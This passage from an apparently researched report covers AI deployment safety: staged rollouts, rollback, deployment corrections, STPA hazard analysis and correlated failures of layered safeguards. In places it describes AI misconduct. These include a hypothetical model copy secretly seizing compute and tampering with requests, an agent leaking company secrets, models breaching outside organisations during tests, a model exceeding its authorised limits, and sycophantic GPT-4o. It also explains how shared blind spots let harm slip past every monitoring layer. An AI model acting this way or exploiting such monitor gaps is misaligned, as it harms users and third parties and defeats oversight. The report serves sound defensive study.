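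These precautions may reduce performance somewhat. In the robot experiment, upgrades that went through every check ended with a task success rate of 67.4 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent when each upgrade replaced the old skill immediately. The difference was not statistically significant. By the last round, however, immediate replacement had an unsafe activation rate of 60 per cent, while the checked upgrades had no unsafe activations.

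### How much harm a small stage prevents

The harm from a faulty release is roughly

*failure rate × conversations a day × share of users reached × days until the old version is back.*

The last term includes the time to detect the fault, to decide and to reverse the release. For a service with 10 million conversations a day and a version that fails once in 1,000, four days give these figures:

| Share of users | Conversations a day on the new version | Failures in four days |
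| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100,000 | 400 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 2,500,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 40,000 |

The table assumes that the team needs four days whatever the size of the stage. This overstates the benefit of small stages, because they produce evidence more slowly. Suppose an alarm sounds after 50 confirmed failures. That takes about seven minutes at full release and nearly two and a half hours at a 5 per cent stage, but either way 50 people have received a bad answer. The smaller stage reduces harm only after the alarm. If the team then needs a day to decide and roll back, the full release causes another 10,000 failures and the 5 per cent stage another 500.

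By the same formula, halving either the time to restore the old version or the number of users on the new one halves the harm done during the restoration. The most harm comes from a slow rollback with every user already on the new version, as happened when OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

### Faults that a small stage misses

A short trial is unlikely to reveal rare failures. By the formula that gives an attacker's chance of at least one success, it takes about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, where *p* is the probability of failure in each conversation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations takes about 30 million to find. The service handles that many in three days at full release, but a 1 per cent stage would need 300 days, and few companies would hold back an update for that long.

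The first week at 1 per cent covers 700,000 conversations. If none of them fails, the team can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 230,000, but there could still be up to 43 failures a day at full release. That might be acceptable for bad travel advice. If each failure could kill someone, the company would need another safeguard, such as a limit on what the system can do.

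A common fault can also go unnoticed, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Start | Effect | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | Corrected from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
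| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, about the share of traffic in a cautious first stage, and continued for weeks. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the fault much worse, and on 31 August it affected 16 per cent of those requests in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

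A hypothetical calculation shows why a fault affecting 0.8 per cent of answers is hard to detect. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2 per cent of normal answers and 10 per cent of faulty ones. The fault then raises the overall rate from 2 to 2.06 per cent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary daily variation. With 16 per cent of answers faulty, the rate rises to about 3.3 per cent. Anthropic noticed the jump in complaints on 29 August but did not immediately connect it with the traffic change.

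The company already tried new versions on small canary groups and ran benchmarks and spot checks. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause.

Rollback still had the great advantage of not requiring an explanation of the bug. The word-choice bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on, and Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the change there anyway as a precaution.

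Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on live systems. Complaints about Claude Code returned the following spring, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traces them to three separate changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that one of the changes, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. Changing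 a default back is quick, so most of those 34 days must have been spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

### What has to go back together

Engineers need to save all the parts of the service together each time they release a version, because a partial rollback leaves an untested mixture of old and new parts.

| Part | What can go wrong if it does not go back with the rest |
| --- | --- |
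| Weights | The fault remains, because training put it there. |
| System prompt | The old model follows instructions written to correct the new one. |
| Filters | A probe that reads one model's internal activity gives meaningless results on another. |
| Tool permissions | The old model can use a tool that nobody tested it with, such as one that cancels prescriptions. |
| Memory format | The old version misreads or ignores what the new one stored about a user. |
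| Routing | Some users stay on the faulty version. |

Anthropic had this kind of problem with routing. Its system tended to send a conversation back to the server that had handled it before, so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

Lonkar's list of what to save also includes the versions of connected tools, the switches that turn features on and off, and the steps needed to convert stored data back. He suggests either keeping a snapshot of the memory or making every change to it reversible. A snapshot is simpler, but restoring it deletes whatever users have added since. Even a complete restoration does not reverse what the system did in the outside world, such as sending an email.

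The saved version also has to be good enough to return to. A staged release normally compares the new version with the current one, so a slow decline can pass every check. If each release may be one point worse than the last on a safety test, ten releases can lose ten points. Lonkar proposes comparing the most important abilities with those of a fixed older version, the reference. Replacing the reference requires its own test, and any loss allowed in that test is added to a running total. If a new version may score up to two points below the current reference, and two earlier replacements each allowed a one-point loss, the new version could be at most four points below the original reference. A company that had kept such a reference would have a better fallback than the late-March GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, which was itself too flattering.

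### Measures short of a rollback

Rolling back to an earlier version takes improvements away from everyone and may break the software of customers who have adapted to the new one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set out a range of "deployment corrections", from blocking one user to destroying the model.

| Kind of measure | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Restrict users | Block individuals or groups, or serve only customers on an approved list |
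| Limit the amount of use | Cap prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of products built on the model |
| Limit abilities | Filter answers, reset long conversations, stop customers from retraining the model, allow it less autonomy |
| Limit purposes | Ban high-stakes uses, cut the model off from tools |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, delete it, or forbid its return until an independent review |

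The right response depends on the threat. Blocking accounts works against a criminal but would do nothing about a model that flatters its users, since the people at risk are ordinary users. Resetting long conversations might help a little. Rollback is a poor remedy when the older version has the same weakness, and in that case O'Brien and colleagues propose withdrawing several versions at once.

Their plan for using these measures has four phases. In the preparation phase, the company identifies threats, sets triggers, writes down who does what and trains its staff. A trigger might be evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In response, the company would call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation.

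The second phase, monitoring and analysis, draws on repeated tests, live traffic, outside researchers and news reports. Staff sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as authorised tests, and false alarms.

In the next stage, execution, the company alerts the authorities and other developers who may have the same problem, stops the harm from spreading, looks for the root cause and moves dependent customers to a substitute.

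During recovery, the company decides whether to repair the model or abandon it, compensates customers, and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophe. They also advise companies to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, because companies might otherwise restore a dangerous model too soon to meet the guarantee.

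In their most detailed example, starting at one in the morning, about 15 per cent of a model's answers have nothing to do with the question, because one copy of the model is secretly using the others to get more computing power. An hour later the figure is rising towards 30 per cent. The service automatically closes to all but essential customers when 3 per cent of answers receive a complaint. By five o'clock the security staff have worked out that something has tampered with customers' requests. The senior managers are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down. The company later decides not to restore any earlier model until it knows whether the older ones would do the same.

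The trigger in this story is weaker than it looks, because only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could complain. Software handles the rest. If the 3 per cent refers to all answers, and ordinary complaints are left out, 30 per cent of answers must be wrong before the trigger fires, even if everyone who sees a wrong answer complains. A trigger based on user complaints needs either a low limit or a second trigger alongside it that does not depend on users.

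The plan depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say it does not apply to models with published weights, which anyone can keep running.

### How often operators roll back

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. To find out how engineers had ended each incident, two researchers independently labelled the most severe cases that had a detailed account of the cause, and their labels agreed closely.

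| How the incident ended | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Improvised fix | 22.4% |
| Service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Change of configuration | 13.0% |
| Repair or expansion of infrastructure | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Repair of the code | 7.6% |

Engineers rolled back code or libraries in 8.9 per cent of cases and settings in 6.3 per cent. They used rollback twice as often as they repaired code, even though code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the incidents. Under time pressure they preferred to restore the service first. Rollback helps only when a recent change caused the problem, so it cannot fix a worn-out chip.

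The 15.2 per cent is a share of remedies, so it does not measure how often rollbacks failed. It is also based mostly on outages. Only 14.5 per cent of the incidents involved bad output, and the rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. The study covers a single company, where several of the researchers worked.

The same records show how much depends on detection. People, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Generative AI incidents also took about 70 per cent longer to resolve on average. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner, which is some evidence for preparing in advance. However, familiar problems are more likely to have a guide and may be easier to solve.

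### What a rehearsal must show

Lonkar wants rollback to be "a tested recovery procedure" rather than only an instruction to restore the old prompt. He has not tested one himself, but his reasoning is sound, because a company that has never rolled back a system cannot know how long it takes.

A rehearsal should measure the time from the rollback order until every user has the old version. The company can rehearse on a small group of real users or on spare servers with copied traffic. Using spare servers is safer but may hide a shortage of machines, since restoring the old version for everyone takes far more capacity than a trial. At full release in the earlier example, a 24-hour rollback allows 10,000 failures, while a one-hour rollback allows about 420.

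The rehearsal must also show that the old version works with everything that has changed since it was last in use. Testers should use it to continue conversations and open memories created by the new version, and run the full safety tests on the restored system. They should also confirm that the alarms still work, because monitoring software adapted to the new version may miss the old one's failures.

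In the robot experiment, about one rollback attempt in five failed, even though the system was built for rollback. Qin and colleagues put upgraded skills into use and then disturbed the simulation with noisy sensors, unfamiliar conditions, delayed motors, or all three. They made 48 rollback attempts in each of five runs. On average, 79.6 per cent restored a safe working state, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points between runs. Some attempts may have failed because going back to an old skill does not reduce sensor noise.

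They also estimated the success rate without certain precautions. It fell to 58.3 per cent without a check, made before each upgrade went live, that the old version would still load and that its fallbacks and warning signals would still work. It fell to 52.1 per cent without monitoring after the upgrade. Both estimates came from the records of the full system. A partial re-run came within two percentage points of the monitoring estimate, but they did not re-run the experiment without the check. The results come from a simulated arm with faults that the researchers designed, so the exact rates will not carry over to a chatbot.

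O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on what will replace the model if it becomes unavailable, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages might name nurses as its substitute, but the plan would fail if the hospital had moved those nurses to other work. Switching the model off for an hour, by agreement and at a quiet time, would show whether anyone is there to read the messages.

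## Does hazard analysis find what testing misses?

A rehearsal can reveal that a hospital has nobody to take over from an AI model, but only if somebody thinks to rehearse the handover. Hazard analysts argue that many hazards lie outside the model, in who may give an order, how long a warning takes to arrive and which teams talk to each other, and that questioning or attacking the model will never expose them. The April 2025 update fits this view, since the testers noticed the fault and the managers overrode them. One example proves little, though, and most of the other evidence comes from people who already favour hazard analysis.

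### Google's pilot

Mylius relies on a pilot at Google for evidence that STPA is worth the effort. Two engineers there spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects linked to at least four major incidents, which Google would probably have avoided if it had done the analysis first. Thomas, who co-wrote the method's handbook, was one of the two people who presented the results in 2021.

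Catching four major incidents with less than a year of one person's time would be a good return. But the figure does not show how many other major incidents the analysis would have missed, or how many of the defects it found never did any harm. Causes are also easier to recognise after an incident than before one.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a failure of the kind hazard analysis is meant to catch. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the job of keeping online services running.) A Google program tracks how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 it received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken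 cut, but nobody was notified of this one. It took effect and caused a significant outage.

The program did what its designers intended with the figure it received. They had worked hard on its calculations but understood much less about where its figures came from, which Falzone and Treynor Sloss say is common. The program would have passed a test that gave it correct figures. However, Falzone and Treynor Sloss acknowledge that nobody was looking for this hazard during those weeks, so the analysis explains the outage but did not predict it.

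They also report that analyses, each taking only weeks of engineer time, have found hundreds of scenarios, which Google dealt with before any caused an outage. This is closer to prediction, but once a team has fixed a fault, nobody can tell whether it would have caused trouble. Klein's *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (2025) reports that the method caught critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved a Google team months of rework. A chart in Klein's slides for a later conference shows most failures being introduced during design and surfacing in testing or live use. Klein describes the chart as a coarse characterisation, adapted from Thomas's teaching materials.

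All of this concerns the reliability of ordinary software, where an outage is hard to overlook. A chatbot can agree too readily with its users for a long time before anyone calls it an incident.

### Three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a Dutch tool that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that some artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different stages of its development and use. For the sepsis tool, they worked mainly from one published paper and a meeting with the tool's developers. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

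Missing feedback between teams was a recurring cause. The developers of an image model often use data that another group collected earlier, and they have no regular way to tell that group what is wrong with it. The developers might also receive the wrong safety requirements, or the right ones too close to the launch to meet them.

The sepsis tool gives the best example of a hazard that testing could hide. It is supposed to raise the alarm before doctors suspect sepsis. The analysis identified a risk that the team preparing the data would choose measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. A model trained on them would probably score well on past records, because those measurements help show which patients doctors already suspected had sepsis, but raise the alarm too late on the ward. More testing on the same records would make the team more confident without revealing the problem.

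Rismani and colleagues did not also test the three systems, so they cannot show that testers would have missed these hazards. They note that the method describes everything as commands and feedback, which makes it hard to represent decisions people make together, and that the analysts' own values affect the result. They also warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design.

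### An agent inside an AI company

Mylius analysed an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments for researchers inside an AI company, and that might try to leak the company's secrets. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation, so he could check what STPA added. He chose one of the 18 hazards in a threat model, the agent transmitting sensitive data, and traced four unsafe control actions back to their causes.

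In one scenario, the shutdown comes too late. The blue team detects an attempted theft but leaves the agent running because the company wants an urgent project finished and the team convinces itself that closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff want to stop the agent but have no authority to overrule the research managers, who underestimate the damage a theft would do. The detector worked, so testing it would not reveal the problem.

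The safety case was only a sketch and was not presented as exhaustive, so adding causes to it was fairly easy. Mylius also concedes that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar case, a coding agent at a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed that the company already logged the agent's work, reviewed its code and restricted at least some of what it could do. They then applied STPA and two other methods. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) treats a company's published safety plans as an early design and checks that every command has someone to give it and information to base it on. FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways that ordinary variations in daily work can combine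 to create a hazard even though nothing has failed.

Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps with STECA. The documents named nobody to maintain the access rules, assess catastrophic risks, pause or restrict the agent, or report incidents. They named someone who could extend a deployment but nobody who could cut one back. The researchers accept that companies may have such people without naming them.

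STPA revealed cases where a stop command arrives after the agent has done the damage, either because the person in charge sees the need to act but must go through a slow approval procedure, or because the warning is stuck in a queue. FRAM revealed slower changes. Over several months, a company grants more and more exceptions to its permission rules, drops alarms that have never caught anything, and keeps the same review rules while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight, because the company set its safeguards for the previous model.

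### Testing the organisation

Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of the model would have revealed none of this. They are right, but a company can also test its staff and procedures. The table lists some of the hazards from these studies, each with an exercise that could reveal it.

| Hazard | Would tests of the model reveal it? | Exercise that could |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers delay a shutdown to protect a deadline | No | An unannounced shutdown drill in a busy week |
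| Nobody knows who may restrict the agent | No | The same drill, at night |
| The stop command arrives too late | No | Timing a planted incident from first alarm to stop |
| The sepsis tool learned from doctors' suspicions | No, and its scores may look better | A trial on a ward, with the alarms hidden from doctors |
| Safeguards still fit the previous model | Only if the safeguards are part of the test | Repeating the red team's attacks after each upgrade |

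So hazard analysis does find problems that benchmarks miss, and that red teams miss when they only talk to the model. The case is much weaker when testing includes rehearsals. Hazard analysis is still useful for planning them, because someone has to think of holding a shutdown drill at night, and drawing a diagram of who can stop what is a good way to come up with the idea.

### Different analysts, different hazards

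Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. Similarly, in Walsh and colleagues' drone exercise, the blue team did not anticipate about half of the red team's attacks, although the two teams had different aims by design. Even so, a company that commissions one analysis cannot know how many more hazards a second team would have found.

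Public documents also limit the work, because they describe how a company says it operates, whereas FRAM is meant for observing what people actually do. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice, and they do not rank them because outsiders have no figures on how often things go wrong. They also discarded two early findings, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was an ordinary software problem.

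The most serious gap is that none of the AI studies compared its list with what happened later. The *STPA Handbook* refers to better evidence, from some comparisons in which the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about. Only the analysts using STPA found the cause. This is close to a fair test, because the findings can be checked against a known cause that the analysts had not seen. But the handbook gives no number beyond "some cases", and a reader would also need to know how often the STPA analysts missed the accident.

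The work is also slow and hard to learn. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control diagram in a two-day workshop, mainly because participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a version that takes less work, in which two facilitators and a programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months, roughly 50 hours of work in all. The slides describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive. The programme trains staff to use generative AI, and it has far fewer ways to hurt people than a chatbot does.

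Mylius replies that a company can reuse much of an analysis, since the diagram shows which commands a change affects. This seems right for a new system prompt or a larger group of users. Reuse would help less if the new version could do new things, because the company would have to look for new hazards.

### Language models as analysts

Much of an STPA is asking the same four questions about every command on the diagram, which suits a language model. Carlucci and colleagues used one to propose scenarios and a separate instance to sort them into groups. They warn that the model's suggestions may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and they treat the results as candidates.

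*Who Analyses the Analyser?* goes further in automating the work. In its tool, a language model writes the losses, hazards and control diagram. Ordinary software then creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and way of going wrong, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping any command on the diagram, but if it leaves the night engineer's power to roll back off the diagram, the software creates no entry for it.

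The tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system with models from five suppliers. The researchers regard its output as stable, but they do not show that the entries describe real hazards. They also gave the model 21 rules, such as not inventing safety standards and stating the limits of the analysis. The rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on adversarial prompts that the researchers had not used to write them. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not produce a similar gain.

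The researchers then had the tool analyse itself, to see if it would arrive at the rules its makers had written for it. A strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 rules, and all eight of a second set that covers matters such as keeping records of each run. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the first set and three of the second. Software scored the results by looking for particular wording, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of a language model (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In an early trial, the tool had seemed to cover every rule once it had the full set of instructions, but this result disappeared when the researchers repeated the trial with the models' random choices fixed. The tool raised the most hazards of its own kind when it had no rules.

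They deserve credit for publishing the failed result. Their experiments suggest that language models can make the paperwork quicker and more complete. None of the experiments tests whether a model finds hazards that a human analyst would miss, or how long a person needs to check 183 entries, some of which may be wrong.

### When the test was the hazard

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The developers blame misconfigured test environments, outside partners and late notification.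 All three explanations concern how people ran the tests, which a model's test score does not measure.

A hazard analysis of the test itself could have listed each one. The controllers would be the people running the test, and their commands would include "start the run", "stop the run" and "notify". The entries below are hypothetical.

| What developers blame | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
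| --- | --- | --- |
| Misconfigured environment | The test team starts a run while the test environment can reach outside systems. | Check the isolation before every run, and block the start if the check fails. |
| Outside partners | Neither the company nor its partner stops the run, because each thinks the other is watching. | Name one person who watches the run and can stop it. |
| Late notification | The company notifies the affected organisation long after the breach. | Set a deadline for notification and keep a list of contacts. |

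These entries are easy to write in hindsight, so published analyses of AI agents are a fairer test. In 2025 Mylius listed a similar hazard, an agent that sets up unauthorised connections to outside services, but he analysed only agents already in use and left out testing before deployment. Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to the company, defined losses from its point of view, and left harm to society to a separate, higher-level analysis. A test that harms a stranger was therefore outside the scope of both studies.

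Both choices were reasonable for what the researchers wanted to study, but they show how much depends on the first step of the method. An analyst who leaves testing out of the system will not find the hazards of testing, however carefully they fill in the tables. This evidence suggests that hazard analysis could have found what the tests missed only if someone had already thought of the tests as dangerous.

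Knowing about a hazard does not remove it. In September, after the summer's disclosures, a settings mistake again let an OpenAI model reach the live internet, this time during training.

### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing also had a success that month. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

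A control diagram could not have shown that this particular model exceeded its authority badly enough to justify holding it back. An analyst could have written "the agent acts beyond its authority" about any recent agent, including the version that OpenAI had already released. That entry would give the company a reason to check for the problem and to limit the damage if it occurred. For a decision about one version of a model, the test result is more useful than the list of hazards.

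Hazard analysts can answer that the tests worked because OpenAI knew what to look for. By September 2026 several of its agents had exceeded their limits, so the need to test for this was clear without a hazard analysis. The case therefore supports testing for a known danger but is weak evidence that testers will find an unknown one. It also relies on OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot tell what the model would have done after release.

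### A study that would settle it

Mylius proposes that AI companies try STPA on a single threat with one or two people, record the hours spent, and compare the results with the hazards they already know about. This would show whether the method finds new hazards and how long it takes, but not whether those hazards are real. To find that out, researchers would have to apply both STPA and testing to one deployment and see which hazards occur.

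Before the release of, say, a coding agent, several teams would do a hazard analysis of it and several others would test it, with the same number of hours and the same access to the company. With only one team of each kind, the study couldn't separate the quality of the method from the skill of the team. The testers would be allowed to run drills as well as attack the model, since otherwise the study would repeat the unfair comparison with benchmarks. Each team would write down predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, such as "at night, the engineers on call will need more than an hour to get approval for a rollback".

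A referee would keep the lists sealed. For a year, people who had not seen the lists would record every incident and near miss. Other people would then match the incidents with the predictions, without knowing which team had made each prediction.

The company could not leave a dangerous fault in place for the sake of an experiment, so the referee would have to hand over serious findings at once. The company would record each time a resulting repair prevented an incident, and count it as a correct prediction. The score would need to include both the share of predictions that came true and the share of incidents predicted, or the team with the longest list of predictions would win.

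Suppose the study covered 20 incidents, and the analysts predicted 12 of them and the testers eight, with five on both lists. The analysts alone would then have predicted seven and the testers alone three. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three, so the study could not show which was better. With 100 incidents in the same proportions, the split would be 35 to 15, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Few deployments have 100 serious incidents in a year, so the study would have to count near misses or combine several deployments. AI companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, which suggests that there are enough incidents to study.

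The kinds of incident would matter as much as the totals. If the analysts' seven incidents all involved delays and missing authority, and the testers' three all involved the model's behaviour, a company would know when to use each method. In this example neither side predicted five of the 20 incidents, and the company would have only monitoring and rollback to deal with those.

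## Do the layers fail together?

When nobody has predicted or tested for an incident, a company depends on its remaining layers to catch it. People usually justify having several layers by multiplying together the chances that each one misses an incident, but this works only if the layers miss different things.

### From Swiss cheese to AI

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Every slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. Nuclear engineers call a similar idea defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) proposes this approach for AI and describes the US nuclear regulator's version, which includes access controls, physical barriers, emergency measures and "redundant and diverse key safety functions". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*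 (2023) had already applied Reason's comparison to AI companies, with safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency as slices.

The idea has since become official advice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers" and gave the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth as a core principle of risk management. Developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters and monitors, it reports, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

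Vaccines, masks and hand-washing work in different ways, so a virus that evades the vaccine is no more likely to survive soap. The layers around an AI system may have much more in common, which would make them more likely to fail together.

### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a chat service has three layers: a filter, a monitor that reads whole conversations, and a human reviewer. Each misses 1 harmful conversation in 10. If their misses are independent, all three miss 1 in 1,000 (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10).

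Now suppose that 1 harmful conversation in 100 is of a kind that all three layers miss, perhaps because it is in a dialect that none of them handles well, while each layer still misses 1 in 10 overall. Of 10,000 harmful conversations, 100 get through for this reason. Each layer misses 1,000 in total, including those 100, so it misses 900 of the other 9,900, or about 9.1 per cent. If the layers fail independently on these, about seven more get through (0.0909³ × 9,900). The total is 107 in 10,000, or 1.07 per cent, roughly eleven times as many as if all their failures were independent. A service with 100 harmful conversations a day would miss about one a day instead of one every ten days.

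| Number of layers, each missing 10% | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 1% of cases defeat every layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% |

The ten-layer case comes from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025). Dung and Mai point out that if the ten layers always failed together, the chance of failure would be 10 per cent, the same as with one layer.

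Engineers call a single fault or event that defeats several layers a common-cause failure. In the example, halving the shared weakness would reduce the total from 1.07 to 0.59 per cent, while halving every layer's miss rate without changing the shared weakness would reduce it only to 1.01 per cent.

### How nuclear engineers estimate it

Reactors have duplicate pumps, valves and generators, and engineers do not assume that these fail independently. The simplest correction, the beta factor, is the probability that when one component fails, a common cause takes out the others too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe a more detailed one that US reactor risk assessments commonly use. Analysts take failures from operating records and sort them by how many duplicate components failed together. If *n*ₖ failures took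 out exactly *k* components in a group of *m*, the alpha factor is

*α*ₖ = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ).

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the general estimate of *α*₂ is 0.0107. In a pair of pumps, both would therefore fail in 107 of every 10,000 failure events, and only one would fail in the other 9,893. Each pump would fail about 5,054 times, and its partner would fail with it in 107 of those, or 2.1 per cent. If each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail together about 21 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

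The factor also varies with the cause of the failure. For environmental causes, such as heat or debris, it is 0.0347, more than three times the general figure. Analysts can make this distinction because the regulator's database records why each component failed.

Shared failures fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in the four years 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will be harder to make as data become scarcer. They treat redundant software as a separate problem, and the regulator has asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could support estimates for digital systems. Shared failure in redundant software is the nuclear problem closest to the one AI companies face, and those companies do not appear to publish a comparable record of their own safeguards.

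### What AI layers have in common

A company can build its chatbot, filter and automatic reviewer from the same base model. If that model does not recognise that a message about "taking a break from the tablets" is dangerous, all three may miss the danger. Buying the reviewer from another company helps less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public text, build on shared models and test against shared sets of questions.

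Layers can also share a blind spot in what they measure. In April 2025 both OpenAI's offline tests and its A/B trial lacked a measure of sycophancy, so the trial could not make up for the gap in the tests. A single wrong setting can also make several layers fail together. For example, a routing mistake that sent 1 per cent of users to servers without the filter might bypass the monitor and the logs too, and nobody would know that those users had no filter.

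The same people often run several layers, so an engineer who has not thought of a hazard will leave it out of the analysis, the test plan and the list of alarms. A deadline can shorten the red team's work, the first stage of the release and the review of alarms in the same week. Carlucci and colleagues also found ways for controls to weaken together over months.

### Models that make the same mistakes

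Researchers have measured how often language models fail together, mostly on exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

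This affects any layer in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues had some models mark others' answers, the markers scored weaker models too high because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

Newer studies report similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions and found that many high-risk errors were unanimous. A company that treated agreement between three models as proof that advice was safe would have passed those errors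 on to patients.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of this agreement, since models that answer correctly when the key is wrong would seem to share a mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on estimation questions, where small models' errors had a correlation of about 0.64 to 0.67. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having wrong keys, and removing them made little difference.

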